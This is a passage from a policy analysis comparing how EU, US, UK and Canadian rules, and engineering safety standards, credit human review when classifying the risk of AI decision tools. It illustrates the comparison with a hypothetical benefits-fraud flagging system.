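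The rule also suits the timing of classification, because the provider has to classify the system before placing it on the market or putting it into service. At that point, the provider could only forecast how often reviewers will correct the system's output, and it usually does not employ those reviewers.

The best argument for classifying AI by intended purpose is that the tier determines the required oversight without also depending on it, so an agency cannot get a lower tier by promising careful review. If classification gave credit for reviewers who existed mainly on paper, Robodebt would have received that credit.

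### What the class fails to register

The drawback of this stability is that the class can stay the same even when harm changes greatly. The first two rows below use the benefits agency's figures from the previous section, and the third uses the medical summaries.

| Change in practice | Effect on harm | Effect on EU class |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers go from careful to hurried | Uncorrected wrong flags rise from 2,165 to 4,700 a year | None |
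| The agency disbands its manual selection team | A ten-day outage leaves 4,000 claims unselected instead of 1,000 | None |
| Case handlers stop reading most of the reports behind an exempt summary | Omissions that get through rise from 20 to 160 | None, unless this changes the intended purpose |
| The agency adapts an exempt document sorter to rank claims by suspicion | Depends on the sorter's errors and how many reviewers catch | Becomes high-risk, and the agency takes on the provider's obligations |

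This matters less than it might seem for the fraud tool, because it is already in the high-risk category and the oversight duty applies to hurried and careful offices alike. Any incentive to keep paying for careful review has to come from that duty or another source, not from the risk classification.

The gap is wider for exempt tools. An agency might rely on its summariser so completely that none of its staff could assess a claim from the original reports, and the tool would still perform the same task that qualified it for the exemption. Data protection law and the US "principal basis" test come closer to accounting for this reliance, because both depend on how far a decision is actually based on the output.

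Self-assessment makes the gap harder to spot. The provider decides whether its own system is exempt, and if it is, neither the provider nor the agency has to meet the obligations for high-risk systems. The European Commission expects the provider's written assessment to describe the system's purpose, the listed use, the condition that applies and why the system does no profiling. The Commission does not ask for evidence from agencies that use the system.

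The provider must register the exempt system in an EU database and give authorities its assessment whenever they ask. Authorities can also re-evaluate the system, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages agencies to look up a system in the database when they buy it. An authority that relied on the paperwork alone could catch a supplier that had called a fraud score "preparatory", but it could not tell whether case handlers had stopped reading the reports that a correctly classified system summarizes.

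### When the duties apply

None of the Annex III duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the Annex III list, the four conditions or the profiling rule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same start date. By that month, European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

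The guidelines are also late. The Act required the European Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it published a draft on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. In September, the Commission's web page *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred to the draft, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

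Agencies have more time to bring tools they already use into compliance. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The draft guidelines, which predate the amendment, still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems. A benefits agency that launched its fraud tool in November 2027 could halve the time caseworkers spend reviewing each flag in spring 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply, because the software's design would not have changed.

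## Rules that ask how far a decision rests on the output

Under M-25-21, which OMB titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a tool's risk tier depends partly on whether staff base their decisions on its output. If the benefits agency were part of the US federal government, its fraud tool could therefore be in one tier in the careful office and another in the hurried one. European and British data protection law has a similar threshold, which determines what rights the claimant has.

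### The principal-basis test

AI is high-impact under M-25-21 if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, health and safety, and access to housing, credit, jobs and critical government services. Stopping someone's benefit plainly has such an effect, so for most decisions about individuals the question is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision.

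OMB's memorandum does not list "principal basis" among its defined terms. An agency cannot avoid the high-impact classification simply by adding human oversight, since a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". But under a footnote, an agency can use AI within a sensitive process without the use being high-impact, as long as the output is not actually a principal basis for the decision.

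OMB also presumes that fifteen categories of use are high-impact, including traffic control, risk assessments of asylum seekers, ruling on benefit claims, detecting fraud against government services and screening applicants for federal jobs. Read literally, the list covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for agency action, so an agency would have to settle whether it does, which is the hardest question, before the presumption applied. But elsewhere OMB describes the categories as automatically presumed high-impact. On that reading, the subject matter triggers the presumption, and the agency has to show that the output is not a principal basis.

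To rebut the presumption, an "appropriate agency official" explains in writing why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer can reverse the finding at any time and must give it to OMB on request. The agency also publishes a summary.

A waiver is harder to get. It leaves the use in the high-impact class but excuses the agency from one or more of the safeguards. The chief AI officer must personally find that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and recertify it every year. An agency therefore needs less authority to take a tool out of the class, which removes all the high-impact safeguards, than to drop a single safeguard from a tool that stays in it. This gives the agency a strong incentive to argue that the tool's output is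 not a principal basis for its decisions.

### What makes a hiring tool high-impact

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, published a detailed interpretation of the test on 27 August 2026 in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). Kupor, OPM's director, wants agencies to adopt more AI and cut the average time to hire to 80 days. The memorandum gives OPM's views, formed in consultation with OMB, but agencies still make their own determinations.

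Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency must identify what in fact supplies the justification for a decision. A human signature does not settle this. But if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the decision has its own justification and the output is generally not a principal basis. The same tool can fall on either side of the line:

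| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising résumés against minimum qualifications | An official reviews the whole application and justifies the decision from it | Officials approve the summaries without examining the applications |
| Proposing rejections or explaining why a candidate fits | The official checks the reasons against the application and records an independent conclusion | The official's recorded reasons restate the AI's without that check |
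| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's answers, and certifies it | Nobody can trace or review how the AI reached the score, even if an official certifies it |
| Drafting qualification requirements, scoring plans or interview questions | Officials revise the draft and validate it against the duties of the job | The agency does not perform and document that validation before use |

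An AI summary might state that an applicant lacks the year of specialised experience a job requires. The rejection rests on the résumé if the official checks the job history there and finds no such experience, but on the summary if the official just clicks "approve". To let officials make that check, Kupor requires the AI to identify the documents behind each finding and the agency to keep them accessible to the official. The agency must also check samples of the AI's output for accuracy, especially output that would remove someone from consideration.

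For scores, however, the official does not have to assess the candidate from scratch, because the scoring plan and the candidate's own answers are supposed to supply the justification. The official need only review how the AI derived the score, "including in summary form", and confirm that the plan yields it. This works well for a plan that awards one point per year of experience, but less well for one that awards up to five points for clear writing. An official can trace a score of four to a particular paragraph, but that does not show that the paragraph deserves a four, and the AI has still made the judgement that determines the candidate's place on the list. Kupor's position on scores that nobody can trace is more convincing, since an official who cannot see how a score was derived has no independent reason to accept it.

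Drafted criteria affect people before anyone has applied. An unnecessary degree requirement excludes every applicant without the degree, so careful review of individual applications will not correct the fault. Kupor relies on an existing federal regulation that requires agencies to show that their criteria relate to the job. This condition is the easiest of the four to enforce because the agency can finish validating the criteria before the first application arrives.

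The memorandum also covers software that checks the paperwork before a final job offer. Kupor adds the condition that the absence of a flag cannot replace an official's required certification. This condition would be useful well beyond hiring. The benefits agency has no equivalent for the claims its tool does not flag.

### Whether an agency can know in advance

An agency has to classify a tool before deployment because some of the high-impact safeguards apply before launch. Kupor's model wording for rebutting the presumption has the agency describe "the specific facts of the workflow", but at that stage it can mostly describe only how it plans to use the tool. The agency can't see whether officials "in practice ratify" the output until they are working through a queue of real applications under a deadline.

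Before classifying a system, an agency could run a pilot and track how often officials open the underlying documents, which could give some evidence of how far they rely on the output. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them. The results may not hold if less experienced people take over after the launch, as happened at HMRC.

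M-25-21 requires agencies to train operators and monitor use only for high-impact AI. If a tool falls outside that class because the agency promised careful review, the memo does not require the agency to check whether the review happens once the tool is running.

Kupor partly fills this gap. An agency that adopts its optional model wording commits to revisiting its determination if audits show that the review is not working as described. Agencies must also verify periodically that AI-assisted hiring applies veterans' preference correctly, remains accessible to disabled applicants and leaves an auditable record. The list does not include checking whether officials read the applications. The accuracy sampling tests the AI, so a tool can pass even if the officials using it no longer read the applications.

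### What a written record can prove

The determination is supposed to rest on documents showing that the official used their own judgement to justify the decision. One of Kupor's conditions is that the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents. Officials who approve everything will usually meet this condition. For example, if 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, then in 95% of cases an official who accepts them all still reaches the result that the documents support.

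Auditing a small sample of results would not help much either. Suppose an AI proposes rejecting 600 applicants and 30 of the proposals are wrong. At the two offices' correction rates, the careful office would wrongly reject about 13 applicants and the hurried one about 28. An auditor who reread 100 of the 600 applications would expect to find about two wrongful rejections in the careful office and five in the hurried one. Chance alone could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

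The written reasons are also ambiguous. An official who agrees with the AI after careful reading may well use similar words, since there are few ways to write that an applicant has no nursing licence, while an official who has read nothing can paraphrase the AI's text. The requirement that the AI cite its evidence makes honest checking quicker, but it also gives a careless official page references to copy. Some officials will also sincerely believe that they reached their own view when the summary had shaped it. OMB acknowledges that risks can arise whether or not the people making a decision know how far the AI influenced it.

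Records are much more useful for disproving independent judgement than for proving it. If the official's reasons repeat a mistake in the AI's summary that one look at the résumé would have exposed, the official probably did not look. A log showing that nobody opened the file is stronger evidence. To gather evidence that officials do judge independently, an agency could have them record a provisional conclusion before they see the AI's output. That would take up some of the time the tool was meant to save, but the agency could do it for a sample of applications.

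These rules are also hard to apply because most real decisions have more than one basis. OMB's phrase "a principal basis" allows for others. Kupor tends to treat the question as a choice between the AI's output and the official's judgement, but also expects officials to rely on the whole application package, including the AI's summary. If an official gives equal weight to a score and an interview, the score is arguably a principal basis for the decision, even though the interview supplies an independent reason. OMB's wording points to classifying this use as high-impact, while Kupor's reasoning could support the opposite answer.

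### The fraud tool under the US test

Under OMB's presumption, the fraud tool would start as high-impact in both offices. Kupor's memorandum applies only to hiring, but its reasoning also fits the fraud tool. The hurried office independently examines 20% of its flagged claims, so it could hardly deny that the flag justifies most of its suspensions. The careful office examines 90% and would have a reasonable case for rebutting the presumption.

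Even so, its caseworkers never properly examine 10,000 flagged claims a year. Kupor does not say what share of unexamined cases makes a whole use high-impact. An agency could treat 10% as an acceptable lapse, or it could conclude that a tool whose output alone justifies 10,000 suspensions is high-impact regardless of how the other 90,000 claims are handled.

If the careful office succeeded, none of the minimum safeguards would apply to it, even though 2,165 wrong flags would still go uncorrected every year. Unlike the EU's classification by intended purpose, the principal-basis test takes the quality of review into account, but better review removes either all the safeguards or none of them. The test also measures where the justification for a decision came from, not how many errors remain. A very accurate tool whose output officials simply ratify would be high-impact, while a mediocre one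 could fall outside the class if its reviewers were diligent but bad at spotting mistakes. The class is therefore a poor guide to expected harm. One argument for accepting this is that people affected by a decision have an interest in someone having considered their case, even if the result would have been the same.

### Scores that count as decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. The word "solely" suggests that an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision.

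The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that route in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

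The German court that referred the case saw a gap in treating only the lender's refusal as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have decided nothing. The lender would have to explain the score but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* highlights the fact that mattered most, which was that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". An organisation that produces such a score needs one of the exceptions. For a public body, this will often be a law authorising the processing. The GDPR's recitals mention fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as purposes for which a country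 may pass such a law.

The ruling is easiest to apply in government when one body calculates a score and another acts on it, as when a national fraud unit rates claims for municipal benefit offices. It is less clear whether the ruling covers an agency that both scores and decides claims. The referring court's worry about a gap applies less there, because the agency that must explain the decision also controls the score.

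"Draws strongly" resembles "principal basis", but the two tests use different evidence. Kupor looks for the reasons behind a decision, while the Court relied on how regularly a refusal followed a low score. That pattern is much easier to measure, but it separates good review from bad rather poorly, because even a conscientious reviewer will usually agree with a tool that is usually right. The careful office clears 2,835 wrong flags and 950 right ones, so it confirms about 96% of what the tool flags. The hurried office confirms about 99%. Both could fairly be described as following the tool in almost all cases, yet the careful office clears nine times as many wrong flags.

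Getting the classification wrong can be expensive. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that, after complaints from 171 French drivers, the Dutch regulator found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber has appealed. The case doesn't settle how much human involvement would have been enough, because the regulator treated the decisions as fully automated.

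### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since rewritten Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the test of meaningful human involvement has been part of the statute. Organisations now have more freedom to make significant decisions without such involvement, though restrictions remain where the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as health records. The new Article 22C requires organisations to inform the people affected by such decisions and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

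Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. According to the ICO, this matters because profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the result. A fraud score is a form of profiling, so the benefits agency would have to show more than a caseworker's presence.

The ICO wants organisations to apply its criteria for human involvement to every decision about a person and to record how the human was involved. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The ICO's approach is stricter than Kupor's in one respect, because it classifies each decision while Kupor classifies a use of AI as a whole. In the careful office, the 90,000 flags that caseworkers examine would lead to human decisions and the other 10,000 to automated ones.

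The ICO recommended that monitoring reports flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs, since their decisions may in effect be solely automated (quoted in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). This still seems a sensible way for a regulator to distinguish reviewers who assess the outputs from those who simply accept them. Requiring both conditions avoids penalising a careful reviewer merely for having a good tool.

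Little of this is settled. The ICO's guidance is still a draft, and *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the final version will inform a statutory code of practice. On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out cursory review or, under pressure to process claims faster, to classify it as meaningful.

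The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. The hurried office's decisions would not count as entirely automated under this test, because every caseworker has a button for clearing the flag.

For now, organisations largely classify their own systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many describe their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that solely automated decisions are rare because so many systems keep a person involved. This inference is only as reliable as those descriptions. In the survey figures the update cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% said they checked significantly, but these self-reports do not establish that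 the checking is meaningful.

### Decisions that fall outside Article 22C

Article 22C does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision, however much the tool influenced the outcome. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. Human involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and determines whether the decision is automated. Human intervention is the review that a person can request after an automated decision. A check made after payments have stopped, like the one HMRC moved to the end of its enquiries, comes too late to count as involvement in the decision to stop them.

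Oddly, claimants who suffer the same wrongful suspension can have different safeguards. In the careful office, nobody examines 500 of the wrongly flagged claims. Those households lose their payments through a solely automated decision, so they have all the safeguards in Article 22C. Caseworkers examine another 1,665 wrongly flagged claims without catching the error. If that examination counts as meaningful involvement, those households have none of these safeguards. Households are unlikely to know which group they are in.

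They still have some protection. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review from London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that wider data protection law and public-sector rules will often require human review and transparency anyway. But these duties do not depend on a single threshold, and a claimant has to work out which ones apply.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, proposes filling the gap with a much older rule. In the *Tameside* case, the education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools. The secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but had not established whether it could do so without their help. Lord Diplock asked whether the secretary had put the right question and had taken reasonable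 steps to get the information needed to answer it. The secretary had not taken those steps.

Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation has a similar duty to inquire. A reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable as well as the facts of the case, and it should be more thorough the more the official relies on the output. A caseworker who treats the fraud score as one factor among several might need to know very little about it, but an agency that suspends payments largely because of the score ought to know how often it is wrong, and perhaps its error rate for self-employed people.

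This test has an advantage over the others because the duty varies with the degree of reliance. An agency therefore does not escape the duty by crossing a threshold, and the duty covers the 1,665 households that Article 22C leaves out. It would also apply where the danger of automation bias is greatest, since *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) considers the bias most relevant when an official works alongside an automated process.

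The obstacle is that courts would rarely enforce it. Huq explains that a public authority decides for itself what to investigate, and judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries. It is not enough that further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more heavily an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about that system. That may be right in an extreme case, such as an agency that never tested its tool. The standard seems less likely to help against an agency that has a thorough validation report but whose caseworkers have ninety seconds per claim, because information about the tool's reliability does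 not show how well people review its output.

A household would also have to find out that the agency had used a tool before it could challenge the agency's inquiries. The UK requires central government bodies to publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public on a register. The ICO counted more than 100 systems there by November 2025, including tools for detecting welfare fraud. A claimant can learn from an entry that the department uses such a tool, but not whether it flagged their claim or whether anyone read the file before the payments stopped.

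## Scoring systems that give limited credit for human control

Under the US and data protection tests, an agency that shows real human judgement behind a decision can avoid an entire set of duties. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment gives less credit for human control, which it counts as one of dozens of precautions. A department that takes enough of these precautions gets a fixed reduction in its risk score.

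### The 15% deduction

As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks departments 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to a raw impact score. Questions about data can add up to 55 points and questions about the decision's effects up to 52, together nearly two-thirds of the maximum raw score. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.

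The tool takes 15% off the raw score only if a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: I up to 25%, II from 26% to 50%, III from 51% to 75%, and IV above 75%.

Suppose the benefits agency were a Canadian department and its fraud tool had a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, the score would fall to 76.5, which is 45% of the maximum and Level II. With 61 points, the score would stay at 90 and the tool would stay at Level III. Earning all 77 points would lower the score no further than earning 62.

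| Raw score | Level without the deduction | Level with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–42 | I | I |
| 43–49 | II | I |
| 50–84 | II | II |
| 85–99 | III | II |
| 100–126 | III | III |
| 127–149 | IV | III |
| 150–169 | IV | IV |

The Secretariat publishes the bands in whole percentages without a rounding rule, so these limits could be off by a point or two. No system can drop more than one level, and most scores stay at the same level after the deduction. The deduction is proportional, so it takes more points off higher scores. Although the scheme is meant to be strictest with the most dangerous systems, about a sixth of the possible scores at Level II can drop to Level I, while more than half of those at Level IV can drop to Level III.

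Published assessments confirm the arithmetic. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant that the department was developing to help its staff clear a backlog of federal pay cases. The assistant had 37 mitigation points, and its raw score of 54 fell by 15% to a final score of 46, rounded up from 45.9. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which covers two tools that the immigration department uses on work-permit applications, lists 35 mitigation points and no deduction under the same version of the questionnaire. So the cut-off for the deduction in that version must have been 36 or 37 points.

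The deduction did not change the level of PSPC's assistant. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, also from that version, puts a system with a score of 30 at Level I, so 30 was less than 26% of the maximum score. PSPC's 54 was therefore less than 47% of the maximum, and the assistant would have been at Level II even without the deduction.

Kaye (2024), who interviewed two officials overseeing the tool, explains in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the Secretariat sets a question's points by its importance relative to the other questions. The 15% discount is not an estimate of how much harm the safeguards prevent, and the careful office and the hurried one could get the same discount. Because departments complete the assessment themselves, it helps that a small discount limits how much they can gain from optimistic answers. It is less clear why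 a department should get the 15% discount at 62 points and none at 61.

The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where not knowing earns no credit, but not for risk questions, where a department that hasn't found out how badly a mistake could hurt people gets a lower score than one that has found out and answered honestly. In Australia, by contrast, assessors who are uncertain must choose the higher rating.

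### What the questionnaire asks about reliance and review

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the wording of the questions. Several concern the agency's dependence on the system or the official's part in the decision:

| Question, in short | Score it affects | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen if the department did not deploy the system? | Risk | Whether the department could give it up after years of use |
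| Is a non-automated alternative available for a long outage? | Risk | How many cases staff could handle that way |
| Will the project have major effects on staff numbers or roles? | Risk | Whether staff who keep their posts also keep their skills |
| Is the automation full or partial? | Risk | Whether officers examine the output |
| Does the system make assessments that need judgement or discretion? | Risk | Whether officers still use their own |
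| Does the department log overrides? | Mitigation | Whether the overrides were right |
| Does the department provide training on automation bias? | Mitigation | Whether staff catch more errors afterwards |

The tool has no question about how often reviewers catch the system's errors. The closest one is about monitoring for changes in the system's performance, which could stay stable while the reviewers got worse at checking it. The Government of Canada also gives each answer a fixed weight in the tool's code, so a department that logs overrides gets the same points whether its officers override one recommendation in ten or one in ten thousand.

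The weights are small. In the version PSPC used, partial automation added 2 points and the use of discretion added 4, while drawing on several data sources and connecting to other IT systems added 4 each. Employment and Social Development Canada earned 2 mitigation points because staff could override the system and 1 for logging overrides. The 2025 wording drops the question about whether staff can override the system but keeps the one about the log.

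The mitigation questions now average less than 2 points each, and a department can miss 15 points and still get the deduction. If its privacy and data-quality paperwork were good, it could probably get the deduction without either the override log or the training on automation bias.

Partial automation can also leave very little human control. Employment and Social Development Canada trained a model to sort recalculations of Employment Insurance claims, which rose from about 300,000 a year to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the programme can then close claims for which the model predicts no change. Officers look at a closed claim only if it is selected for a random spot check or the claimant asks about it. Under the ICO's standard for spot checks, the closures that nobody examines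 would be solely automated decisions.

The department nevertheless described the system as partial automation that needs no discretion, and rated its effect on people's economic interests as little or none. It reports that the model is 90% accurate in identifying no-change claims. If that means one closure in ten is wrong, closing 10,000 claims would leave 1,000 people with the wrong benefit, some of them underpaid. Staff can override the model, but that helps these claimants only if someone opens their files.

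IRCC goes further. Its tools approve the eligibility of routine work permit applicants, and officers then decide whether each person is admissible and make the final decision. IRCC trains officers not to let the triage results influence them, and its quality assurance process monitors whether they reach the same positive eligibility findings as the tools. This monitoring provides much better evidence if the officers haven't seen the tool's finding, but the questionnaire doesn't score the result either way.

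PSPC reports that its assistant has cut the time staff spend on one type of pay case by an average of 22%. That would be a real gain if staff spent less time searching for rules, but it would weaken review if they spent less time checking the assistant's answer. The assessment is the same in either case because it records that staff keep control of the decision.

### What the Directive requires at each level

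Human involvement matters more at the next stage, when the level determines the safeguards. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a fraud tool that dropped from Level III to Level II under the 2023 directive would no longer need a human decision-maker, a continuity plan for outages, or the approval of the agency's deputy head. Staff would need only documentation, not training courses. A high score on the mitigation questions could therefore remove safeguards against both poor review and institutional reliance, even if few of the points came from measures against either problem.

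The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from that November, describes the human role more fully. It kept the rule on who makes the final decision. At Levels I and II, people would also take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system, and at Levels III and IV they would check its output for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would document overrides at every level and use them to find and correct problems. The draft also extended training to Level I but dropped the requirement for continuity plans, so addressing dependence on the system would rely more on the question about a non-automated alternative.

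The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the resulting amendments to 24 June 2025. The final version numbers the duties differently from the draft, so the details may differ too.

Meeting these requirements does not lower the level, so a department cannot escape the Level III requirement for a human decision-maker by appointing one. This protection is incomplete because some safeguards that the level requires also earn mitigation points. Suppose the fraud tool scores 90 at the design stage with 60 mitigation points, which puts it at Level III. The agency then arranges the training that Level III requires, which adds 2 mitigation points at the second assessment, before launch. The new total of 62 moves the tool to Level II, so the rules have allowed the training to help remove the requirement for it.

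PSPC's assistant was still at the design stage and running on synthetic data when it got its deduction. Many of the 2025 questionnaire's mitigation questions at that stage are in the future tense, such as whether there "will" be a process for logging overrides. The second assessment asks whether the process exists, but neither assessment requires the department to show that it works.

### Credit for the operator's role

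Safety engineers have been deciding how much credit to give human operators for much longer. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), sorts software into five control categories:

1. Autonomous software controls hazardous equipment with no chance for anyone or anything to step in before an accident.
2. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent an accident.
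3. Redundant fault-tolerant software needs someone or something else to complete its commands, or supplies information for critical decisions, with several independent protections against each hazard.
4. Influential software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator doesn't need to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. The last category has no effect on safety.

Engineers combine the category with the severity of the worst accident to get a criticality index from 1 to 5. Index 1 requires analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Higher indexes require less work, and index 4 requires only safety testing. Where the accident could kill someone, autonomous software gets index 1, and software that only influences an operator gets index 3. The operator's role lets engineers skip the design and code analysis, but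 they still have to analyse the requirements and architecture and test the software in depth.

This relief reduces the work required on the software but does not permit removing the operator. Doing so would move the software to a more demanding category. Under Canada's system, by contrast, a lower level can remove the requirement for a human decision. A public agency could follow the military arrangement by keeping human review compulsory and reducing technical testing where that review is good.

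The categories are harder for an agency to apply. A caseworker has to confirm the fraud flag before payments stop, which resembles the third category, but that category also requires several independent protections. One caseworker with ninety seconds and the same records as the tool does not meet that requirement. An agency that considered only the confirmation step would give the tool too much credit for human control.

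The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's 2014 framework for software as a medical device draws a related distinction among software that treats or diagnoses, software that "drives" clinical management and software that "informs" it. Software drives management if, for example, it helps with a diagnosis or identifies early signs of disease that guide the next test or treatment. Software informs management if it gathers relevant information or sets out options without triggering an immediate or near-term action.

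The framework combines the software's role with the seriousness of the patient's condition. For a critical condition, software that treats or diagnoses is in category IV, the highest, software that drives management is in III, and software that informs is in II. For a serious condition, each type of software is one category lower. A clinician may make the final decision in all these cases, so that does not automatically lower the category.

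The fraud flag clearly drives the next step, while a neutral summary of a housing file would inform it. The distinction is useful to an agency because a flag and a summary create different risks even when the same official signs the decision. But, like the EU's classes, it is based on the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for, so the summary's category would not change if officials began to decide from the summary alone. Clinicians can also rely too heavily on a summary, but a doctor will often see the patient again and learn that the treatment hasn't worked, while a caseworker may never hear from the household.

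### Credit for the operator's success

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and its controllability, which is the ability of the driver or others nearby to avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Lesser hazards receive no level.

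The standard's guidance classes a hazard as "simply controllable" if at least 99% of people could avoid harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90% could, and difficult to control or uncontrollable if fewer could. For the most severe and frequent hazards, these classes lead to levels B, C and D respectively. If a fault makes the steering pull to one side, the carmaker gets a level one step lower when 95% of drivers can hold the lane, but no reduction when only half can.

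Neither of the benefits agency's offices would get credit on this scale, since they correct 57% and 6% of wrong flags. The comparison is loose, because the scale uses the share of drivers who cope with a given fault, while the agency's figures are the share of errors that caseworkers correct over a year. Still, it shows that engineers would not relax the design of a dangerous system because of a check that fails two times in five, even though such a check may prevent a great deal of harm.

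The standard's approach to evidence is more directly useful. Under its guidance, a test in which all 20 participants succeed can support the "normally controllable" class. This result shows with 95% confidence that at least about 85% of drivers could cope, slightly below the nominal threshold. Showing 99% with the same confidence would take about 300 participants with no failures, which may not be feasible, according to the guidance. A public agency that wanted credit for very reliable human review would have the same difficulty, especially if it needed separate results for self-employed claimants.

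ISO 26262 also assumes that drivers are fit to drive, have a licence and follow the law. The equivalent for caseworkers would be to assume that they are trained and rested and have time to read the file. An agency cannot assume this if it bought the tool because of staffing pressure.

Chemical plants use layers-of-protection analysis to estimate how much operators and other protections reduce the frequency of accidents. Analysts multiply the frequency of the event that could start an accident by the probability that each independent protection will fail when needed. In *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, typically allows a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. Counting that response can therefore reduce the estimated accident frequency to a tenth, provided that the plant meets several conditions.

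The alarm must be clear and reliable, and the operator must have enough time to respond, commonly at least ten minutes for a simple action. The plant must have a written procedure and train operators in it. The response must be independent of whatever caused the event. An operator gets no credit for responding to an alarm from the control system that has just failed, or for catching their own mistake. The plant must also keep records that let an auditor confirm all this.

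With the usual tenfold credit for human review, the benefits agency's 5,000 wrong flags would become 500 wrongful suspensions. The careful office leaves 2,165 and the hurried one 4,700. An agency that copied the standard figure into its assessment without measuring its own reviewers' performance would greatly underestimate wrongful suspensions in both cases.

The conditions transfer much better than the figure does. HMRC's payroll check used records separate from the travel data, so it was reasonably independent for employees, but it did not protect the self-employed. HMRC failed the timing condition by moving the check to after payments had stopped, and the training condition by giving the enquiries to temporary staff. An assessor who had required HMRC to meet every condition before counting the check would have withdrawn the credit before the rollout began.

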